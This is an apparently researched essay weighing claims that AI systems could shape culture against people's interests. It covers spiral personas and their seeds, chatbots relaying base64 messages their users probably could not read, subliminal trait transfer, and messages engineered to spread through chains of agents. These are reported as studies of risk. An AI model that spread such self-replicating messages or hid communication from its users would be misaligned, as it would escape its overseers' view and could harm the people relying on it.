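Another reader pointed out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa. Most of the world's ideas spread without Xhosa hosts, so Kulveit's reasoning seems to imply that global culture should evolve to destroy the Xhosa and every other small ethnic group, but it has not. The comparison has a weakness, though, because an idea that starves or poisons the Xhosa would usually do the same to its other human hosts, while AI systems don't need food or clean water.

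The history of the Xhosa also gives Kulveit some support, because it shows that indifference can do great damage when the people who hold an idea want what others have. Ideas about colonial settlement spread among the British, who lost nothing when the Xhosa suffered, and the governor, George Grey, used the famine to move settlers onto Xhosa land.

Another commenter doubted that the old limit was ever strong. Chinese elixirs of immortality, some of which contained mercury, poisoned people for centuries, and handwashing caught on very late, because the effects of both were slow or hard to trace. The commenter expected the successful ideas among AIs to be whatever models most readily repeat. Such ideas might be very strange, but they need not recruit or harm people.

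When someone asked for concrete examples, Kulveit gave six:

- People decide that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and give them resources.
- People agree to upload their minds to computers, with unclear results.
- People "merge" with AI and lose control of their own actions.
- People plug themselves into machines that supply pleasure and stop caring about the real world.
- AI-run culture gradually restricts people's freedom in the name of preventing harm.
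- An ideology claims to have solved morality and asks people to make sacrifices for fairly arbitrary ends.

The person who had asked found the list useful but was not convinced that it described a new kind of crisis. They replied that people already use their resources badly, and that falling for an AI ideology would differ only in degree.

Most of the six examples begin with someone convincing people, so people would still be hosts of these ideas. AI systems would matter as a reservoir. A belief that led everyone in a town to upload themselves would normally disappear with the town, but AIs that had stored it could then persuade the next town. The best evidence for Kulveit's argument would therefore be an idea that AI systems kept going after people had dropped it.

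### Sydney, glue and spirals

Neither Sydney, the volatile personality of Microsoft's early chatbot, nor the recipe for pizza with glue meets that test, because people did much of the spreading in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that models reproduce Sydney unusually easily. Fame could explain that just as well, since famous characters appear often in training text. Researchers could compare Sydney with fictional characters that appear there about as often. If models adopted Sydney's manner with less prompting, fame would not be the whole explanation.

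Spiral personas are a more serious case. Adele Lopez described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025) after reading posts from hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. From April 2025, many people reported that their chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a character preoccupied with spirals, recursion and its own consciousness. They posted the characters' manifestos online, along with short prompts called seeds that were meant to produce similar characters in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and about half worked.

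Some users were upset to find strangers posting what they had taken for their own discoveries. This suggests that the themes came from the model rather than from users copying one another. People still spread the themes by writing the posts and pasting messages from one chatbot to another. In one exchange the chatbots switched to base64, an encoding that few people can read unaided, so the users probably could not follow the messages they were passing on.

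The activity declined in August 2025, which Lopez attributes to OpenAI's brief retirement of GPT-4o. If Lopez is right, one company's decision can remove, within a day, most of the AI systems that carry a pattern. But Lopez had no comparison group and did not count cases systematically.

A commenter objected to the word "parasitic" because people who believe that an AI is conscious and in trouble may post on its behalf out of kindness. The commenter argued that nobody can predict which patterns will spread without knowing what such people believe. Lopez replied that a host can have good motives and still be harmed, which is a fair defense of the word. But if the users' beliefs drove the spread, the episode shows that a machine-made idea can appeal to people, as Sydney did, not that it can spread or survive without them.

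In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, draws predictions from comparing AI personas to parasites. A persona that depends on a long private relationship should become fairly harmless, because the user must stay well enough to return. One that gets people to post material for future models to learn from can do more harm, because the user only has to post once. If AIs pass a pattern directly to one another, nothing selects against harm to people, but Douglas calls it "pretty unclear" whether harm would then increase. He also expected distinct strains to appear within about a year, each suited to its own route of transmission. If spiral personas still looked much alike in late 2026, that would count against the theory.

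### When machines do the choosing

An idea can also spread regardless of people's tastes, even if people still read it, when machines decide what reaches them. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), including Kulveit, tested whether language models prefer text written by language models. They had models write alternatives to human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same models or others then recommended one of each pair. Human judges chose from the same pairs without knowing who had written what.

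| Item described | Models chose GPT-4's version | People chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human figures matter because models might prefer GPT-4's descriptions only because they are better. For products, people preferred the human-written descriptions, while models strongly preferred GPT-4's. Only 13 people took part, six for each type of item, so the size of the gap is uncertain. With text from the older GPT-3.5, people's and models' preferences hardly differed for films.

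If the product figures held in a real market, AI assistants could change which descriptions succeed without making most of the choices. When assistants make a share *x* of the choices, GPT-4's version wins 0.36(1 − *x*) + 0.89*x* of the time, which passes one half when *x* is about 0.26. Above that share, sellers would do better with AI descriptions even though people preferred the other version.

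*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the results to see whether each model favored its own writing in particular. The estimated extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and the analysis would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more. The models instead shared a preference for certain AI writing. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument better than self-preference would, because a style that many models favor can spread through all of them.

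Studies of hiring are more mixed. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent human ones, and that this preference was stronger in larger models. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters and nine of those models score them. The evaluators largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters (an average rank correlation of 0.63), and their preferences followed features of style such as readability and closeness to the wording of the advertisement. When the evaluators were also given the candidate's CV, the correlation fell to 0.27. A preference for machine style may therefore matter most when an evaluator has little other information.

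Pagan and colleagues included no letters written by people, so they could not test for a bias against human writing. They did find some preference among models for their own letters. In the worst pairing of models, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which model had written their letters.

People remain necessary in all these settings because they buy the products and decide whether to let a model screen applicants. But selection no longer has to depend on human taste. This is the clearest evidence for the change in selection that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and the older critiques don't predict it. In Adorno's account, producers repeated what sold to people, whereas here a model can choose a description because of a preference that human readers don't share.

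### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Models can also pass on traits through material that has no meaning for people. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

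Readers could not have seen any sign of owls in those numbers, so human taste played no part in passing on the trait. But people arranged every step, and the trait generally failed to pass between models with different base models, which would make spreading difficult.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that comes closer to ordinary conversation. Agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps) shifted one another's animal preferences through harmless-looking discussions that contained specially selected words.

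### Moltbook and the people behind it

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site whose users are meant to be AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to be developing a culture without people. They appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language.

Li (2026) checked how much of this came from the agents themselves in *The Moltbook Illusion*. The agents' software normally wakes them on a regular schedule, so Li treated evenly spaced posts as a sign of autonomy and irregular ones as a sign of human intervention. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent looked autonomous and 54.8 percent looked human-influenced. None of six widely shared episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. About 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have.

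Timing is an imperfect guide to how much a person influences an agent's posts, because an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons, and one that posts on schedule may still repeat its owner's opinions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) concludes that the site's data can't show whether a particular account is an agent acting alone, an agent following a person's directions or a person posing as an agent.

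Kulveit's argument depends more on whether agents can keep an idea going than on who started it, and on Moltbook they mostly didn't keep ideas going. Li found that a thread's distinctive content faded by half in less than one step of replies, even in threads that autonomous agents had started. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that agents rarely argued or returned one another's attention, and that information seldom left the site. Changes to the site's instructions altered how much agents posted overnight, but their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, so those traits probably came from the underlying models. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 and then fell more than tenfold.

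### Ideas passed along a chain of agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues removed people from the transmission. In one experiment, an agent with a message to spread met a fresh agent for a short conversation. The researchers then erased both agents' memory of the conversation but kept their files. If the second agent had saved the message, it met another fresh agent, and so on for up to ten steps. Some messages contained an ideology, such as concern for whales or the supremacy of AI, and others contained an instruction to do something on the computer.

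Several messages survived to the end. Agents that had copied an instruction into the file they read on waking passed it on about 55 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for agents that had saved it elsewhere. At 55 percent, a message would keep spreading if each agent met at least two others.

The ideologies were harder to preserve. Agents retold them in their own words, and the content drifted toward something more acceptable to the models. A message about American dominance turned into one about the type of computer the agents ran on. The messages that lasted usually included instructions to copy them word for word.

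Getting the messages to spread still took a great deal of human work. Ordinary attempts rarely spread, so the researchers had a language model write candidate messages and improve them over many rounds of testing. The agents also had little else to do, and those with a task of their own often failed to pass the message on. In a small imitation of Moltbook that the researchers built, the same method produced no message that spread by conversation alone. On the real site, they found several attempts to spread such messages, but none was very successful.

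Nothing in the older critiques resembles a message that survives being passed from one host to another ten times without a human reading it, so this part of the AI claim is new. So far, messages have survived this way only under favorable conditions that people set up.

The model assumes that AIs pass on an idea equally well however much it harms people, but in the experiments harmful messages generally spread less well than benign ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on none of the harmful ideologies. A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped transmission almost completely, and some agents given the warning persuaded the sender to delete the message. In the model, the idea with a *v* of 2 would die out again if AIs passed it on fewer than 1.33 times instead of 1.6, a cut of about a sixth. Developers may therefore be able to replace the old limit with one they train into their models.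 But GPT-5.4 passed on harmful instructions about as readily as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models won't necessarily have that limit without such training.

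## Who benefits from culture shaped by AI

If an idea can spread among AI systems without people, it may succeed without benefiting anyone. Earlier critics usually identified someone who benefited. Adorno and Horkheimer pointed to the owners of the culture industry and the wider economic order, while critics of the attention economy point to platforms and the advertisers who buy attention from them. Postman was the least inclined to name a beneficiary, since he saw no conspiracy behind television, but in his 1998 talk he told people to ask which groups and industries each new technology favors.

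Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme case in which people are "no longer benefiting" from culture, which instead serves "whatever objectives emerge from the interaction of AI systems". Even the shareholders of AI companies would not benefit in that case.

People can gain from a system that isn't run to serve them. Pigeons gain from the crumbs outside a bakery, but the baker wouldn't change the recipe for them. It therefore helps to ask who can change the system as well as who receives the money.

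| Possible beneficiary | Evidence that AI-shaped culture serves it |
|---|---|
| AI companies and their shareholders | They collect the profits and can alter or close the product |
| Advertisers | They earn more from the ads than they pay, and the product changes to suit them |
| States | A change in the official line soon appears in what AI tells people |
| Users | They would pay to keep the product, and can get it changed when it fails them |
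| AI systems with goals of their own | They hold on to money or influence against the wishes of the people who run them |
| Ideas that merely spread well | They persist although no person gains from them and no AI system pursues them as a goal |

### Companies that spend more than they earn

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026). Its revenue covered about 48 cents of every dollar it spent. Consumers and businesses each provided about half the revenue. Nearly 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, while 1.2 billion used it each week.

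Shareholders have no profits to collect yet, but their stakes have become very valuable. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Early investors who sell at that price to buyers betting on future profits keep their gains whatever happens later.

The evidence about control is clearer. 孙 also reports that OpenAI put more resources into Codex, its programming tool, and dropped other projects, including a video app. A company that can drop a cultural product because programming looks more promising still controls that product.

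### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on February 9, 2026. Adults see them on the free version and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. The company had published its rules in January, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026):

- Ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and they carry a label and appear separately.
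- Advertisers can't see conversations, and OpenAI doesn't sell them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalization, and OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads.
- OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

During the test, OpenAI also barred ads near health or politics and in the accounts of people it believed to be under 18. The company set these rules itself and can revise them, and some of the details have already changed. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI wrote that if several advertisers matched a conversation, the most relevant would come first. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), by October a language model was working out what the user wanted over several messages and running an auction. The outcome of an auction can depend on relevance, but it also depends on how much advertisers bid.

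Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. The company has told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads this year, about 7 percent of the $35 billion it projects in total revenue (Axios 2026). In early December its finance chief said ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). That is about $2.50 a year for each weekly user. OpenAI's target for 2030 is $100 billion, or $83 for each of today's weekly users. The company will face much more pressure to relax its rules if it tries to reach that target.

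The promise about time spent protects users less than it seems to. OpenAI now earns money from most ad campaigns when someone clicks or when the ad leads to a result such as a sale, according to its post *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Unlike a television network, which needs viewers to keep watching, a chatbot funded this way earns more from a two-minute conversation that ends in a hotel booking than from an idle hour. Critics of the attention economy would need to watch for chatbots steering users' decisions as well as wasting their time.

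Adorno and Horkheimer thought that advertising protected large firms, because only they could afford it. But many small businesses advertise on ChatGPT, which now has more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Still, advertisers may not keep much of the gain. Suppose two hotels each make $30 on a booking, and one in ten clicks on their ads leads to a booking. A click is worth $3 to either hotel, so their bids will push the price toward $3, and OpenAI will get most of the profit from the ads.

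Adorno and Horkheimer also complained that a reader glancing at *Life* or *Fortune* could scarcely tell the advertisements from the articles. OpenAI prevents that confusion by labeling the ads in ChatGPT, but the labels can't show whether an answer favors a sponsor. Researchers could test for this by asking ChatGPT for hundreds of product recommendations every week and checking whether brands appear more often after they start to advertise, compared with similar brands that don't advertise. If they did, advertisers would be getting influence over answers, which OpenAI has promised not to sell. Comparing free accounts with ad-free ones wouldn't settle the question, because both may use the same model.

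### Who is in command?

The idea that nobody controls culture is older than AI. Adorno and Horkheimer argued that the power of an irrational society forces the culture industry to plan products that do people's thinking for them, and that commercial agencies handle this force in a way that gives "an artificial impression of being in command". On this view, a studio head who rejects an unusual script is passing on pressure from society, and he would lose his job if he resisted it.

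OpenAI's turn to advertising looks like an example. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads "a last resort" in 2024, and the company introduced them less than two years later while it was losing billions of dollars. Anthropic resisted this pressure, announcing in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of ads. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which makes the choice easier, and it took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, more than OpenAI.

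Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition can lead companies and governments to an outcome none of them chose. Adorno and Horkheimer had already said much the same about the film studios, but in their account the people at the top still got rich without being fully in command. They traced technology's power over society to the people with the strongest economic hold on it, and joked that the directors' published incomes should settle any doubt about the social usefulness of films. In the extreme AI scenario, even the people at the top would not gain.

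### What states get from propaganda

States have used AI for propaganda, but what they gained is less clear. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes two campaigns. The Russian one ran a fake research center in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The center's local employees apparently did not know who was behind it and did much of its research themselves (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators of the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments attracted little attention.

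The campaign with the widest reach relied on old-fashioned impersonation. Russian operatives said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report about one event prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's admirers, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

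The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused, so they may have benefited more reliably than the state that paid them. OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a business for hire, and that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, saw a larger change in the Iranian case, because AI helped the operators write well enough for real publications to accept their work.

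OpenAI can report only the campaigns that use its products and that it catches, and it is not always neutral. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that posted material attacking American data centers, which OpenAI depends on. OpenAI found no evidence that this material had spread much beyond the campaign.

States have more control over the chatbots they regulate. Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot has refused to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Such rules let a state change what millions of people read without creating fake journalists. Researchers could test how closely these chatbots' answers follow the state's position by asking about a policy just before and just after the government reverses it.

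### What users gain

More than a billion people use ChatGPT without paying for it, and investors cover much of the cost. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported that American users would want to be paid an average of $98 to give up generative AI for a month. They estimated the total benefit to Americans at $97 billion in 2024.

That is strong evidence that users gain something, but students who valued TikTok highly would still have paid for everyone to leave it. Showing that the $98 is a net benefit would require also asking users what they would pay for everyone to lose access together. Users also have little direct control beyond complaining, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, or leaving.

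Even Adorno and Horkheimer acknowledged that audiences benefited from going to the cinema, though they credited the building rather than the films. A housewife could sit in the dark for a few hours with nobody watching her, and unemployed people could keep warm in winter.

### Machines and ideas as beneficiaries

An AI system already appears to have made money from culture. In 2024 Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey, attracted a large following on X with crude jokes and an invented religion. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Someone then created a cryptocurrency based on its jokes, the bot promoted it, and the currency's market value briefly passed $1 billion.

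Truth Terminal often wrote that it wanted money and freedom, but a model can write that without having any lasting goal. Ayrey controlled the bot and its wallet, and traders who timed the currency well made the profits. Better evidence that an AI itself benefits would be a system that kept its money when its owner tried to take it back, and spent it on the same ends in many different situations. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves, but they give no example.

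Ideas could also count as beneficiaries, but only in the sense that more copies of them exist, because nothing can go well or badly for an idea. Even in the cases closest to this so far, people have gained. Researchers learned something from the messages that agents passed along a chain, and the operators of fake music listeners collect royalties.

### Customers, staff and owners

One reply to the extreme scenario is that every cultural system so far has needed people to pay for it and run it. Adorno and Horkheimer conceded this when they wrote that "demand has not yet been replaced by simple obedience." They pointed out that the film industry had grown before the First World War by following what sold at the box office. OpenAI still needs subscribers, its advertisers need customers, and the Russian front needed researchers.

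Kulveit and colleagues accept this about the past, noting that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. They argue that AI could end that need. The reply therefore describes the present well but can't rule out the extreme case.

If a company's AI systems made works for other companies' AI systems, with no human staff or customers, any profit would still belong to the company's shareholders, most of whom are people or funds that invest for people. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this in their milder case, in which people live well on investments or public payments after their work has lost its value.

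Competition could keep owners from using their wealth. Suppose two AI companies each start with $100 billion and earn 20 percent a year. One pays half its earnings to shareholders and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 20 percent. After 20 years the first has about $670 billion and the second about $3.8 trillion. If every owner avoids taking money out for fear of falling behind, almost all the machines' work could go toward further growth, and the owners would be rich only on paper. But they could still vote to pay themselves. The last human beneficiary disappears only if owners lose that power, either because the law stops protecting their claims or because they can no longer control the systems.

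### Why remedies depend on the answer

In every case from 2026, some person benefits by selling shares, drawing a salary, winning a customer, pleasing a superior or getting help with a recipe. The prediction that no human will benefit depends on owners losing control of their property as well as on AI replacing workers and audiences.

A culture that benefits nobody can seem to exist already if benefit means living well. Adorno and Horkheimer could have said that nobody truly gained from Hollywood, since they thought success was a myth that held even the successful captive. The AI claim would then describe something that was already true in 1944. It describes something new, which hasn't happened, if benefit has its ordinary meaning of getting money or what one asked for.

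As long as someone benefits from culture shaped by AI, governments have familiar tools. They can tax the owners, regulate them, break up their companies or put the companies under public control. But if competition drives the owners, replacing one of them will do little, because the next will face the same risk of losing business. A ban on ads in conversations about health, for example, would have to cover every chatbot company so that none lost business by obeying it.

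None of these tools works on a system without an owner. A fine deters only someone who cares about losing the money, and a court order has no effect if nobody can make the change it requires. Laws requiring every AI system to have a legally responsible owner who can shut it down would therefore need to be in force before the extreme case arrives, while systems still have owners.

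## Who may judge that a culture is bad for the people who enjoy it

Before a government can regulate AI-made culture for harming people, somebody has to decide that it does, and the people who enjoy it may disagree. Defenders of popular culture have long argued that critics of Hollywood and pop music mistook their own taste for other people's interests. The same objection applies to the claim that AI will make culture bad for its audience.

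### The critics' record

Adorno's writing on jazz is some of the best evidence for the objection. In 1936 he doubted that jazz owed much to Black music. In 1953, after bebop had emerged, he described jazz as a fashion that had barely changed in decades, and he heard the sound of a jazz band as an invitation to be castrated. In 1987 the US Congress declared jazz a "rare and valuable national American treasure".

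Clement Greenberg, who dismissed Tin Pan Alley as kitsch, imagined a Russian peasant choosing between a Picasso and a battle scene by the painter Ilya Repin. He thought the peasant would prefer the Repin because it took no effort to understand. Greenberg later admitted that Repin had never painted a battle scene, so both the peasant and the painting were imaginary. He also cited Norman Rockwell as a maker of kitsch, but Kommers and colleagues point out that Rockwell now has his own museum.

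The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offered an explanation for such confidence in *Distinction* (1979). In his surveys from the 1960s, about half of manual workers counted "The Blue Danube" among their favorite pieces, while university teachers and artists avoided it and often chose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. Bourdieu argued that families and schools teach these tastes, which then pass for natural refinement and help educated people look down on others. A critic's judgment that a waltz is shallow may therefore reflect little more than his education.

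However, Bourdieu only partly supports defenders of popular taste. He thought workers had learned to like what they could afford, so their taste was no freer than the critics'. The origin of a judgment also doesn't show that it is wrong. Doctors, for example, are right to disapprove of smoking even though they learned to do so at medical school.

The American sociologist Herbert Gans made a democratic case for popular taste in *Popular Culture and High Culture* (1974). He divided the public into several "taste publics", each with its own standards, and argued that critics judge works from the artist's point of view while most people judge them by what they offer the audience. Gans called high culture better in some respects, but enjoying it takes schooling that many people never had, and he thought that until they had it, they deserved culture that was good by their own standards.

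In *In Praise of Commercial Culture* (1998), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that markets had freed artists from dependence on a single patron. He also thought that pessimists unfairly compare the best work of the past with everything made today. If only one song in a thousand lasts, a listener today hears the best 0.1 percent of the songs of 1941 alongside everything released this week. Comparing AI slop with Beethoven is unfair for the same reason.

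Critics who say a culture is bad for its audience claim to know strangers' interests better than the strangers do. Their record is poor, and some of them treat the audience's disagreement as a symptom of the problem. Critics therefore need to show some harm beyond bad taste.

### An attack on the industry, not its customers

Adorno's defenders reply that he was attacking the industry, not the people who enjoyed its products. Kurz (2014), in *The culture industry in the 21st century*, contrasts him with conservatives who disliked mass culture because it meant that culture was no longer reserved for the educated. Adorno and Horkheimer mocked such "guardians of culture". In Kurz's account, they objected to social control, and the alternative they implied was a better culture for everybody. Kurz admits that Adorno and Horkheimer shared some of the educated class's loyalties, but finds these more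 in their tone than in their argument.

The reply answers the charge of snobbery better than the charge of paternalism. A critic who wants the best for moviegoers still has to explain how he knows they are being controlled when they believe they are having a good time. Adorno's comments on jazz are about the music and its fans as well as the companies that sold it.

### Wants that move toward what is on offer

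Kulveit and colleagues' definition of alignment relies on what people want, which leaves critics no special authority and so seems to avoid the question of who may judge. But they accept that culture also shapes those wants, so a culture could score well on their definition by changing people to suit it.

Suppose people want to spend two hours a week with AI companions, but work and social life come to be arranged around ten. If their wishes move halfway toward ten every year, they want six hours after one year, eight after two and nine after three. The gap between what they want and what they get has shrunk from eight hours to one, but only because their wishes changed. They still get eight hours more than they originally wanted. But the wishes of someone who grows to love opera could change in the same way, so the change can't by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

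Sahoo calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing" because people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but a change in what they value doesn't feel like a loss. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit expects that disempowerment "will probably feel fine", because people will develop a culture that explains why handing the future to AI is moral progress. He adds that the Xhosa would have chosen to kill the cattle if they had held a vote.

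The claim that AI culture could disempower people who are content with it is close to Marcuse's idea that people can enjoy satisfying false needs. The mechanism and the prediction are the same, so this part of the AI claim is Marcuse's idea under a new name. Like his theory, it is hard to test, because a believer can take complaints as a sign of disempowerment and contentment as a sign that the disempowerment is well hidden.

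Contentment is evidence against the theory only if people are less likely to be content when the theory is true. Suppose 90 percent of people would be content in a culture that served them and 60 percent in one that had drifted away from their interests. Someone who thought the two equally probable, and then learned that a randomly chosen person was content, should lower the probability of drift from 50 to 40 percent. If drift were perfectly hidden, 90 percent would be content either way, so neither contentment nor complaints would be evidence about drift. Anyone who believes drift is perfectly hidden therefore cannot cite public unease about AI as evidence of it.

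Sahoo says only that people "may never" feel the loss, so some might notice it. Many do now, since most Americans surveyed by Dolezal and colleagues thought AI was narrowing the range of ideas online. Likewise, a minority of the Xhosa refused to kill their cattle.

Sahoo proposes that permanent citizens' assemblies do the judging, with members chosen by lot and places guaranteed for cultural minorities. The assemblies would set binding rules for each class of cultural AI before companies could release it, while people's values were still their own. Companies would need permission to release new kinds of product and would have to show that the products were safe.

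This lets ordinary people decide instead of critics, but it also means judging future culture by today's tastes. Dozens of American towns restricted jazz in public dance halls in the 1920s, and an assembly that had to approve new music in advance might well have done the same. Today's values are also a flawed starting point if, as Sahoo believes, recommendation algorithms have already distorted them.

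### What readers prefer when they don't know the author

Blind tests make the elitism objection harder for critics of AI to dismiss. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) took ten very short stories that had done well in a competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each. Then 101 people compared the pairs without being told who had written each story. They enjoyed the AI story more in 67 percent of comparisons.

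The same readers judged the AI story kitschier in 59.5 percent of comparisons, but the result depended on how they defined kitsch. The figure was 85.1 percent among those who defined it as emotionally charged writing and 31.8 percent among those who defined it as bad art. Klinge and colleagues argue that language models tend toward kitsch because their training favors conventional wording and then rewards whatever raters like. They may be right to conclude that enjoyment is a poor measure of artistic value, but nobody in the experiment rated artistic value, so the claim that the AI stories lacked it rests on the theory.

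Perhaps trained readers would be better judges. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked writers trained at leading American creative writing programs to imitate famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. Language models did the same, first with only instructions and examples, then after further training on an author's complete works. Readers chose the better-written passage from each pair without knowing its source. The figures for models without the further training are converted from the published odds ratios.

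| Readers | Chose AI with instructions and examples | Chose AI trained on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| 28 with creative writing training | About 27% | 58% |
| 516 college-educated general readers | About 57% | 70% |

In the second column, the experts also came to prefer AI, so a critic can no longer use the first column to argue that educated readers see faults that others miss. The further training cost a median of $81 per author, including generating the text.

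The experts agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. They may have been detecting real quality, or, as Bourdieu would suspect, similar programs may have taught them similar tastes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Readers' ratings of a story depend partly on who they think wrote it. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg gave 1,682 people stories by humans or ChatGPT and told them, truthfully or not, who the author was. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), the AI stories scored 6 percent higher than the human ones for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement. The AI stories' ratings rose by a further 3 percent when readers thought a person had written them. In further tests, people identified the author correctly 39 and 52 percent of the time. Readers who said they had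 a literary background did worse than others.

PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who consistently valued creative writing less when told that AI wrote it. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a smaller study, found no reliable penalty. Its 254 participants read an AI-written story with a human name, an AI's name or no name on it. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human name and 4.52 with the AI's. This difference could be due to chance, and the study had too few participants to detect a small penalty.

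The label had a much larger effect on how much work people thought the story took. They typically guessed 148 minutes for the supposed human author and 6 minutes for the AI. People who guessed longer times also tended to enjoy the story more, though they may have assumed it took longer because they liked it.

Il Foglio calls the belief that a story gains value from the life and work behind it an "aesthetic prejudice". That seems wrong for some works. A widow who discovers that a chatbot wrote a friend's letter of condolence learns something about the friendship, and a blind test would hide what matters to her. The author's effort may matter much less for a thriller read on a train.

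These tests used short texts that people read once, so they can't show whether reading such stories regularly would satisfy people for years. They do show that someone who fears an AI-run culture can't assume its works will be unpleasant to read. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that assumption, because people could lose influence over culture even if the works improved.

### The dispute over slop

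Kommers and colleagues defend even the lowest-quality AI works, or slop. They argue that slop fills gaps human creators leave and lets people express an identity or share a feeling. Their main example is a child who would love a video of their father dancing wildly in his underwear. A model can generate the video even though the father won't do the dance.

Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that the example of the child's video doesn't fit the definition given by Kommers and colleagues, who describe typical slop as mass-produced and lacking in communicative intent. The video is made for one viewer and expresses a particular joke. It also serves a private wish rather than a social function, and nobody has asked the father about it.

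This criticism is persuasive. If the video isn't slop, we can infer little from its charm about the thousands of near-identical clips that people upload to earn advertising money.

Nishal and colleagues are less convincing about demand. They argue that platforms manufacture much of the appetite for slop, and that manufactured demand should count less than authentic demand. This revives the distinction between true and false needs without offering a way to tell them apart. Researchers could start by testing whether people still seek out such clips after a month without a feed that pushes them.

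Kommers and colleagues also argue that slop shouldn't be dismissed, because kitsch later gained respect. Nishal and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would rehabilitate spam. They think people could reappraise kitsch because it circulated widely and audiences discussed it for years, whereas a video made for one person has no wider audience to discuss it. But people do share and discuss some slop. In 2025, children in many countries traded jokes and made up stories about "Italian brainrot", a cast of absurd AI-generated animals with mock-Italian names.

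Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* offers older precedents. In eighteenth-century London, poor writers around Grub Street produced pamphlets and scandal for whoever would pay, and Samuel Johnson, Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift all wrote for that market. Low-budget film studios later trained Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese. These examples are the successes people remember, which weakens the precedent. It is also weaker because Grub Street paid Johnson while he learned to write, whereas a publisher that uses a model for its hack work no longer pays a beginner to do it.

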